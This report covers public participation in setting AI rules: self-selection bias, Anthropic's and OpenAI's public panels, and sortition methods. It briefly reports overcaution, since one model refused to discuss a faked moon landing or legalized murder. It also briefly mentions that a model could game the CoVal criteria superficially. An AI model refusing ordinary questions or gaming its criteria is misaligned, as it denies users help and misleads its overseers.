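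People who choose to take part may be more optimistic about AI than the public, even when the sample matches the public on a few characteristics. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to US adults on gender, age and political party. The participants were still more optimistic about AI than the public. Hispanic people and Protestants were also underrepresented, at 6% of the sample against 19% of adults and 31% against 46%, respectively.

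A company that consults its own users adds another layer of self-selection. In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to tell an AI interviewer what they wanted from AI and what they feared. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people answered in seven days. All of them had chosen to use Claude and then to take the interview. People who had tried AI and given up were probably scarce, and those who refuse to use it were absent. The results are good evidence about engaged users, but they cannot show what the public wants. Anthropic has separately surveyed Americans and found them eager for AI's benefits, afraid of the disruption and keen to hold AI companies accountable.

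Inviting people at random reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because most people invited to a citizens' assembly don't accept.

### Why large numbers don't help much

The *Literary Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots showed that a very large sample can still be unrepresentative of the public. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses a short algebraic derivation to show what determines the size of the error in estimates from such samples.

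Give every person in the target population two numbers. R is 1 if the person took part and 0 if not, and G is 1 if the person holds a certain view and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the share of the population that took part. The share of participants who hold the view is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, gives the error:

error = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

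The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far taking part and holding the view go together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), as for any yes-or-no quantity, and the standard deviation of G is σ. Dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The identity holds however the organiser obtained the sample, as long as people report their views accurately. Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Problem difficulty, σ, is greatest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split, and falls to zero when everyone agrees.

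Suppose 1 million people volunteer from a population of 250 million. Then f, the fraction who volunteer, is 0.004, and √((1 − f)/f) is about 15.8. With a correlation of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 15.8 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points.

The typical error of a simple random sample of n people is σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

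effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

In the example, a million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 160 people chosen at random, although the usual formula puts their margin of error at only 0.1 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, so the table expresses it as turnout. In this example, 1 million of 250 million people volunteer, and the public is evenly split on the view in question.

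| Correlation | Volunteers per 10,000 people who hold the view | Volunteers per 10,000 people who don't | Error, in percentage points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 0.8 | 4,016 |
| 0.002 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 1.6 | 1,004 |
| 0.005 | 43.2 | 36.8 | 3.9 | 161 |
| 0.01 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 7.9 | 40 |

In the worked example, people who hold the view are about 17% more likely to volunteer than people who don't. It seems a difference of that size could easily arise in a consultation on AI, where people who like the technology have more reason to take part.

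Recruiting more people through the same channels doesn't reduce the error. If 4 million people volunteer and supporters are still 17% more likely to do so, the error stays at 3.9 points. The quoted margin of error halves, so the organiser becomes more confident in the same wrong answer. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

Size also has to be judged against the population. In a country of 2.5 million people, 10,000 volunteers would be 0.4% of the public, the same share as the million volunteers in the example. With the same correlation, either group would be worth a random sample of about 160 people. Even data on half the US electorate, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than a random sample of 400 if the correlation were 0.05.

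Random selection works because it keeps the correlation close to zero. For a population of 250 million, the typical correlation in a simple random sample is about 0.00006, roughly 80 times smaller than in the example. It arises by chance and is as likely to favour one side as the other.

An organiser can't calculate the correlation between taking part and holding a given opinion from the volunteers alone, since everyone in the data took part. The calculation needs an outside figure, such as an election result. Meng compared a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election with the result, and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to report their support. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Answers about how a chatbot should behave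 can't be checked against an election, so a skewed consultation can go undetected indefinitely. The nearest substitute is to put the same question to a good probability sample.

### A survey with 250,000 answers a week

Official vaccination records provided another such check. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them with three US surveys. The largest, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, collected about 250,000 answers a week. By May 2021 it was overestimating the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size was below 10, meaning its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers a week was also far too high. A more carefully recruited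 panel of about 1,000 people was more accurate than either.

The survey's effective sample size of below 10 follows directly from its error. When roughly half the population has had the vaccine, a random sample of eight people would typically miss the true figure by about 17 points. With some 255 million US adults, the correlation between answering the survey and having had the vaccine works out at only about 0.01.

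Facebook invited a random sample of its active users each day, so people selected themselves by deciding whether to use Facebook and whether to reply. A company that surveys randomly chosen customers is in much the same position.

The survey's operators, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), accepted in *Big data, big problems* that it had overestimated vaccination. But they objected that the effective sample size measures only how accurately the survey estimates a national average, and they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. If a survey is always about 10 points too high, subtracting one week's figure from the next removes the error. They tested its comparisons between places by ranking the states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021, when the states were still hard to tell apart, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By the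 summer it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000.

The objection is sound, and it applies to open feedback on AI. Feedback from enthusiasts may be a poor guide to how many people want a chatbot to refuse a request, but it can still reliably show that refusals became more annoying after an update, as long as the mix of participants stays roughly the same. LMArena draws votes from what *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) calls a "large and changing public". If an unchanged model wins fewer votes than it did a year earlier against the same opponents, people may have become harder to please, or different people may have started voting.

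A steady bias also does not cancel out when the question is whether a majority supports something. If a consultation finds 53% in favour and the true figure is 49%, the mistake will not show up in the trend.

### What open participation is good for

Open participation can reach a wide range of people quickly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew answers from 159 countries in 70 languages. OpenAssistant's volunteers produced text in 35 languages and released it for anyone to use, at a time when most such data was private. Neither project would have been easy to run with a carefully chosen sample. Open channels are also cheap enough to leave running, which is useful because many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion on AI changed often, sometimes from day to day.

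Reach matters most when the aim is to find ideas or problems, because one person is enough to raise them. Skew among volunteers does much less damage to this kind of search than to an estimate of public opinion, which it would ruin. Suppose one person in 10,000 has noticed a particular way a chatbot causes harm. A random panel of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including anyone who has. A group of 100,000 volunteers will almost certainly include at least one such person, and even if the people who noticed are five times less likely than others to volunteer, the chance is still about 86%.

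Open contribution works only if somebody reads what people send. OpenAssistant received far more opening prompts than it could use, and chose among them by lottery. More than 52,000 of its 66,497 conversations were single prompts still waiting to be drawn when the project published its data.

People who volunteer also tend to care about the subject, and a survey that gives everyone one equal vote can hide how much they care. A large majority with a mild preference can outvote a few people who care a lot about the issue. Collective Dialogues, one of OpenAI's grant teams, found in every session a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly opposed.

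Turnout is a crude measure of strength of feeling, however, because people also stay away when they are busy, haven't heard about the consultation, or doubt that anyone will listen. Another team, Inclusive.AI, measured strength of feeling directly by giving participants voting tokens to spread across many statements, letting them put more on the issues they cared about most. According to OpenAI, people saw voting methods as fairer and more democratic when the methods both showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. If everyone receives the same number of tokens, someone with strong views can concentrate their tokens on one issue but cannot gain more influence overall by turning up more often.

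## How have AI companies used panels that match the public?

A company can avoid some of the problems of self-selection by recruiting a group and balancing it against the public before asking it anything. Anthropic did this in 2023 with a panel of Americans, then trained an experimental model on rules the panel had voted for. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank chatbot responses, compared their rankings with its own rules, and changed some of them as a result. Unlike Anthropic, it did not try to match its panel to a particular population.

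### Recruiting Anthropic's panel

Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, which experiments with ways for the public to shape AI development. They recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum and balanced the panel on age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance it on race because PureSpectrum did not track it, as they explain in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

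The organisers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had attracted more spam. According to the paper's main text, people qualified if they had read news about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family. According to the appendix, they needed to have done both. The organisers assumed that the screen would not bias the panel much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and the screen required more than having heard of it.

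Balancing on age or income can't correct this. If older people follow AI news less than younger people do, the panel can still have the right number of older members, but they will be more interested in AI than most people their age. Some of OpenAI's grant teams had found online recruits more optimistic about AI than the public, and screening for interest in the subject could well widen that gap.

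The participants used a modified version of the voting tool Polis, under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic reports an average of 34 votes per person, but its totals give 38 per person and 34 per statement.

The organisers wrote 21 "seed" statements to show the first participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. The final text suggests that the seeds affected the outcome more than the organisers thought. They considered a large effect unlikely because mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seeds, but at least nine of the public's 75 principles closely follow the wording of a seed, and five of those come from seeds based on Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic later cited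 one of the five, on freedom, equality and fair treatment, as an example of overlap between the public's list and its own. Participants had to vote for these statements, so the principles had public support, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that the public and the company think alike.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The organisers first removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. They also removed requests for changes to the product, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no way to do, because the process covered only the text of the constitution.

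Polis groups voters by how similarly they vote, and found two opinion groups. The organisers did not compare votes by age, income or any other demographic, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. So they couldn't tell whether, for example, poorer participants had rejected a principle that richer ones liked.

To choose among the statements, the organisers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement:

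group-aware consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The scoring rule is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement that nobody in one group supports scores 0, however popular it is in the other. Suppose group A makes up 80% of the panel, and 95% of group A and 60% of group B support a statement. That statement has 88% support overall but scores 0.57. A statement that 85% of each group supports scores 0.72, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall.

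Each of the 1,002 panelists voted on only a fraction of the statements, which made the scores less precise. Statements that passed moderation received an average of at most about 139 votes each. If those votes came equally from the two groups, a score of 0.72 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way. The median score was 0.70 and the lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so chance probably determined whether many statements near the cutoff qualified.

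The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be comparable, and thought their training method was more likely to work with a list of similar length and density.

Three people then merged similar statements, so that no idea would carry extra weight just because several participants had suggested it. For example, they reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. Anthropic's constitution had not gone through this process, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. Some of the later differences between the models may therefore come from the repetition in Anthropic's constitution.

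Finally, the organisers turned each statement into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares the resulting 75 principles with the company's 58 and estimates that about half the concepts overlap. The public's list has more about objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

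Some of the public's principles are specific, but others offer a model little guidance, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or "has the most good qualities". The selection rule favours such vague statements because hardly anyone objects to them, whereas people reject statements that take the opposing side in a dispute. The seed statements included ones about putting marginalised communities first, protecting free speech even when it is harmful, and placing individual liberty above collective welfare, but none of these reached the final list.

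The researchers scored division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score if, for example, 80% agree and 5% disagree. They took this as a sign that public input could cross partisan divides. But they accepted that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and they had shown participants no examples of model behaviour.

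The organisers' choices affected the result at every stage. Several of the alternatives below come from the researchers themselves.

| Step | What the organisers chose | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | US adults, partly because several team members lived in the United States | Another country, or several |
| Balancing | Age, gender, income and geography | Adding race, education or party |
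| Screening | Only people who followed AI | Teaching newcomers about AI at greater length |
| Seeds | 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution | Seeds from outside the company |
| Voting | 30 votes before a person could write a statement | Discussion among participants |
| Moderation | Removing demands that training could not meet | Passing them to the company |
| Selection | The product of the two groups' agreement rates | Keeping every statement and weighting it by support |
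| Length | 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's constitution | Another threshold |
| Merging | One principle for each idea | Giving popular or important ideas more weight |
| Conflicts | Leaving the model to balance principles | Asking the panel to rank them |
| Training prompts | The same harmful prompts for both models | Prompts suited to the public's principles |

### How the public's principles changed the model

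The researchers trained two models with the same data, settings and random seeds, so that only the constitution differed. They then compared the two on standard tests.

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
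| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

Elo points measure how often raters prefer one model to another. The 22-point gap in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and means that raters would choose the model with Anthropic's principles about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", apparently by mistake.) The raters were US workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Nobody asked the panel's members whether the finished model behaved as they had hoped.

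The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and race. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

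The two models were equally uneven in how well they reflected different political groups, and both were closer to liberal than to conservative opinion. But the model trained on the public's principles matched every group's poll answers slightly worse, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A panel can prefer a chatbot that doesn't share its members' opinions, so matching opinion polls is a poor measure of whether a model does what the public wants. Declining to commit to an answer may also have helped the model on BBQ, where the questions lack the information needed for an answer.

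In direct comparisons, the model with the public's principles explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether it was faked, and argued against legalizing murder when asked whether it should be legal. The other model refused to answer either question. The researchers had chosen prompts that they expected to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

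The experiment shows that a different list of principles can change a model without making it less capable. The researchers compared the public's list with a company's list, not one from an unbalanced group of volunteers, so the experiment does not show that the panel's balance made the difference. Any group asked for rules in plain language might have stressed objectivity and accessibility. The researchers also trained only one model on each list, which makes small differences hard to interpret, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. Sana and colleagues later used the 75 principles to test models trained on reweighted feedback.

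### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI asked its participants to rank four responses to each prompt on a sensitive subject and explain their choices. A model wrote three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI did not ask participants to write rules or read its existing ones.

That variety matters because people can express a preference only among the options they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the responses models usually generate are too alike to reveal the main ways in which people's values differ around the world. But this limit also means that OpenAI's methods determined which opinions people could choose.

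OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In Anthropic's project, people had voted on general principles and disagreed little.

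The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that another model might read the same words differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. That training could have made the ranker agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The average also doesn't show who disagreed. Everyone might have objected to a fifth of the rankings, or one group might have objected to most of them, and these cases would call for very different responses.

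The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading every response by hand would not be practical with many more participants. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

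### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and distinguished clarifications of existing policy from changes of principle. It said that a change to a rule was less likely to succeed the higher that rule stood in the Spec's order of authority.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services to businesses, describes one of the clarifications, which concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text kept that condition, allowed political content for a broad or unspecified audience, and added that this applied to any topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political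 content.

OpenAI did not adopt two other popular requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had done more research and built safeguards.

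OpenAI's defence is that participants judged each response in isolation. Someone who approves of one tailored political message has not considered the effect of a campaign sending a million of them, and someone who approves of an erotic story may not have thought about children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. This is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as a verdict on policy, but OpenAI designed the survey and was responsible for the missing context. It could have explained the risks to the same people and asked again, and it has acknowledged that future studies need to give participants more context and time to deliberate.

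In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that the company was not the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). By March 2026 the company was retreating. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to a new focus on business customers and to problems in testing, including trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. OpenAI's survey results were the same throughout, so they can't explain the reversal.

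### CoVal, a record of people's reasons

A ranking shows which response someone preferred but not why. OpenAI had also asked the participants to rate criteria for a good response, and it published the ratings in January 2026 as a dataset called CoVal. Participants saw six criteria for each prompt and rated each from −10 to 10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, which no other participant saw or rated.

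Language models removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. On average, about 17 people contributed to each prompt, so a survey of 1,000 people can be very small on any one question. Even a random sample of 17 would have a margin of error of 24 points, and a group that made up a tenth of the pool would have no member among the 17 about a sixth of the time. The people who judged a particular prompt therefore did not necessarily reflect the balance of the whole pool.

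The full version of CoVal keeps conflicting criteria. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the response to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool.

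One example is a prompt from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Two of the four core criteria were that the response should affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones, and that it should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. A pool from different countries, or one with more religious members, might well have produced different criteria.

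To score a response against the full version, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion that it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

They then divide by the highest score a response could achieve. Using the fourth root of the number of raters gives widely rated criteria slightly more weight. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Hitzig and colleagues accept that no method of combining ratings is neutral and published the full data so that others could try alternatives.

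They tested the scores by having 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. They were about as accurate for new participants as for returning ones, which suggests that the criteria reflect more than the quirks of the people who wrote them.

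The researchers also used CoVal to compare five versions of GPT-5. A version that OpenAI had built to comply more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn against simply training models to maximise the score, because a model could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially and the criteria could contain the pool's biases.

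### What the panels could decide

| | Anthropic's panel | OpenAI's panel |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Wrote rules and voted on one another's rules | Ranked responses, and rated and wrote criteria |
| What they influenced | The principles for an experimental model, and one principle in Claude's constitution | Where staff looked for faults in existing rules |
| What they could not decide | How to apply the principles or resolve conflicts between them | Which cases to consider, and whether a proposal took effect |
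| Who had the last word | Researchers, who mostly followed a voting formula | Staff in an internal review |

Anthropic's panel had more control over the text than OpenAI's. Once Anthropic's researchers had settled on a formula for selecting principles, they could not drop a popular one just because they disliked it. They also published the votes and their code, so outsiders can rerun the selection or try another cut-off. OpenAI published its participants' answers too, but outsiders cannot repeat the internal review that decided between the proposals.

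OpenAI's participants influenced rules that the company uses, while Anthropic's panel wrote a full set of rules that was used only for a research model. Anthropic later reported adding one principle from the project to its commercial model's constitution. It is easier to follow a panel's votes closely when no customer will use the result. A company that gave a panel the same control over a commercial product would also have to decide what to do if the panel voted for something unsafe. Neither project tested that situation.

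People tend to agree on general principles, but these don't settle hard cases. Asking people to rank individual responses brings out their disagreements but doesn't produce a general rule. A company could combine the two methods by asking one panel to write principles and then showing the same people how those principles would work in difficult cases, including cases where two principles conflict. The researchers on Anthropic's project suggested much of this when they recommended showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate.

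### Do companies' current rules rest on a panel?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how staff write and approve the company's rules for its models. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. Changes can come from public input, problems found in testing, new products and changes in safety policy. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, but it doesn't say how many came from each.

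OpenAI began using surveys before the 2025 study. By the time it released a new version of the Model Spec in February 2025, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). It said early findings had directly informed some of the changes, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution itself, but took at least one principle from its panel project. In a December 2023 memo on *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company called the project an experiment and said it had trained Claude, its commercial model, on the constitution Anthropic had written. The memo presents the public's principles as a way to find blind spots in a model's design, a more modest role than replacing the company's list. CIP called the experiment a success and hoped developers would build such processes into their main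 models.

In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from the project, to Claude's constitution. The panel's work therefore reached a commercial model, but one added principle does not mean the constitution as a whole is based on the panel's views. It is also unclear how much of the public's input remains in Claude's current rules.

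Panels can also influence models through preference data, without anyone writing a constitution. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries and describes it as the largest and most representative preference dataset with multiple languages and extended conversations. Any developer can get it from Facebook's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but that doesn't show that any company has trained a commercial model on it.

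## How does selection by lot work?

Anthropic recruited its panel through a survey company, so it could consult only people the company could reach. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead invite thousands of people at random from the whole public, then choose the members by lot from those who accept. The members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such assemblies, and that two in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

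Selection by lot is partly meant to prevent suspicion that the organisers picked people who would give the answer they wanted. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, describe a recruiter for an Irish assembly who ignored the procedure in 2017 and 2018 and recruited seven personal contacts as members. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the assembly was biased.

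### Invitations and acceptance

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) says that, according to organisers, 2% to 5% of invited people are willing to take part. Flanigan and colleagues give the same range for average response rates in their 2021 paper. At those rates, an organiser who wants 400 volunteers has to send 8,000 to 20,000 letters. These ranges are for assemblies in general, so a particular one may do better or worse.

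Organisers can't compel people to attend the way an American court can compel jurors, and some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. A simple lottery among the volunteers would reproduce this skew in the panel. Suppose that 18% of the public is not very concerned about climate change, but only 5% of the volunteers are unconcerned. A simple lottery for a panel of 100 would seat about five such people instead of 18. Organisers therefore set quotas, usually as a range such as 16 to 20 seats, and choose only among panels that meet all of them.

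### Why volunteers have unequal chances

Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 10 that needs five of each. A graduate's chance of getting a seat, called the inclusion probability, is 5/80, or 6.25%, while a non-graduate's is 5/20, or 25%. A simple lottery would give everyone a 10% chance, but it would seat eight graduates on average and produce five of each in only about one draw in 46.

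The unequal chances in the draw make up for unequal acceptance. If half the public has a degree and the organiser sent 1,000 letters to each group, 8% of graduates and 2% of non-graduates accepted. Multiplying each rate by that group's chance in the draw gives 0.5% for both, so a letter was equally likely to lead to a seat whether or not the recipient had a degree.

Volunteers' chances of selection become extreme when very few of them can fill a quota. If a panel needs someone from a remote island and only one islander volunteers, that person is certain of a seat whatever method the organiser uses. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, studied data from nine real selections and found that the quotas guaranteed somebody a place in four of them.

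Overlapping quotas can also leave some volunteers with no chance of selection. Suppose a panel of 10 on climate policy needs five people from the city and five from the country, and also five who are concerned about climate change and five who are not. The volunteers are 10 concerned city people, 10 unconcerned country people and 80 concerned country people. Only the concerned city people can fill the five city seats, and they use up all five seats for concerned people. The 80 concerned country people have no chance, because no unconcerned city people volunteered to balance them.

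### LEXIMIN

Before 2021, organisers' software typically picked members one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would make a quota impossible to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. LEXIMIN, which Flanigan and colleagues introduced in *Fair algorithms*, sets those chances deliberately.

LEXIMIN builds a lottery over whole panels that meet every quota. A volunteer's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. LEXIMIN makes the lowest inclusion probability as high as possible, then raises the second lowest as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on upwards. The software can't list every panel, because the number of ways to choose 100 people from 1,000 has 140 digits. Instead it starts with a few panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then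 adds the panel that would most improve the lottery, and repeats this until no addition would help. The last step is a random draw from the finished lottery.

The researchers compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a method the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used. They ran both on data from ten real assemblies. The table shows five of them.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Chance in a simple lottery | Lowest chance under LEGACY | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
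|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across the ten assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be selected under LEXIMIN had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had in a simple lottery. In every assembly except MASS LBP's, where the quotas were easy to meet, LEGACY left some volunteers with almost no chance. In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a smaller chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

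The volunteers with the lowest chance of selection under LEGACY had several characteristics that were too common in the pool. Such people can't fully make up for this by volunteering more often. The average chance of selection was typically more than 100 times the lowest, and nobody can be 100 times as likely to volunteer as the average person when the average is 2% to 5%.

LEXIMIN is fairer to volunteers, but that does not necessarily make the panel more representative of the public. The researchers checked one assembly for groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as young women, and found that the two methods represented them about equally well.

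LEXIMIN's lottery can also take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned it into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits. Volunteers could check their chances beforehand by seeing how many of the panels included them.

### Equal chances for people or for panels?

*Maximally Random Sortition* proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. An organiser can explain this as drawing names at random, checking them against the quotas and starting again until a draw meets them all. For the panel of five graduates and five non-graduates, this would take 46 draws on average. Redrawing would be far too slow for a typical medium-sized assembly, which has 20 to 30 quotas, so the software reaches the same result by counting valid panels.

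Making every valid panel equally likely can give volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN does. Suppose 24 people volunteer for a panel of two, which needs one man and one woman, and one person with a degree and one without. The volunteers are 10 men with degrees, 10 women without, two men without and two women with. The first two groups can form 100 valid panels, and the last two can form four. If all 104 panels are equally likely, each of the 20 people in the first two groups has a 9.6% chance of a seat, and each of the other four has a 1.9% chance. LEXIMIN gives all 24 people an 8.3% chance.

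The argument for LEXIMIN is that everyone willing to serve should have as equal a chance of being chosen as the quotas allow. Engelstad, quoted by Flanigan and colleagues, calls this kind of equality the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition".

The argument for the uniform draw is that giving people equal chances doesn't determine which panels can come up. In the small example, LEXIMIN's software could give everyone an 8.3% chance by using only 12 fixed couples. A particular man could then serve only with a particular woman, and 92 of the 104 valid panels could never occur. Which couples were used would depend on details of the software. In a uniform draw, the pool and the quotas alone determine each panel's chance, so organisers have no room to influence the result. The result is also harder to predict, which makes it harder for an outsider to know in advance whom to bribe.

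On data from real assemblies, each method does better at what it was designed for. Across 47 assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 8.0% under LEXIMIN, 3.4% under the uniform draw and 2.1% under LEGACY. But the uniform draw produced panels with more distinct combinations of characteristics, scoring 0.914 against LEXIMIN's 0.823 on a scale where higher is better. The researchers also removed the quotas for one characteristic at a time. In many of these tests, none of the panels that LEXIMIN's software used met the removed quotas by chance.

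A compromise gives each person the same chance as LEXIMIN but makes the choice of panel as random as possible. In the small example, everyone would still have an 8.3% chance, but all 104 panels could come up. On the real data, its panels were almost as varied as those of the uniform draw, scoring 0.910. It seems the best choice wherever the software can run it. But within the time limit it produced results for only 48 of 86 assemblies, compared with 78 for the uniform draw, and in some of those 48 the chances were only part of the way to LEXIMIN's.

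A public lottery is also less exact for very random selection methods, because a short list of panels can only approximate them. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, the published guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, nobody's chance of selection will differ from its intended value by more than 2.5 percentage points. That is a wide margin for someone whose intended chance is 5%.

### People who misreport their characteristics

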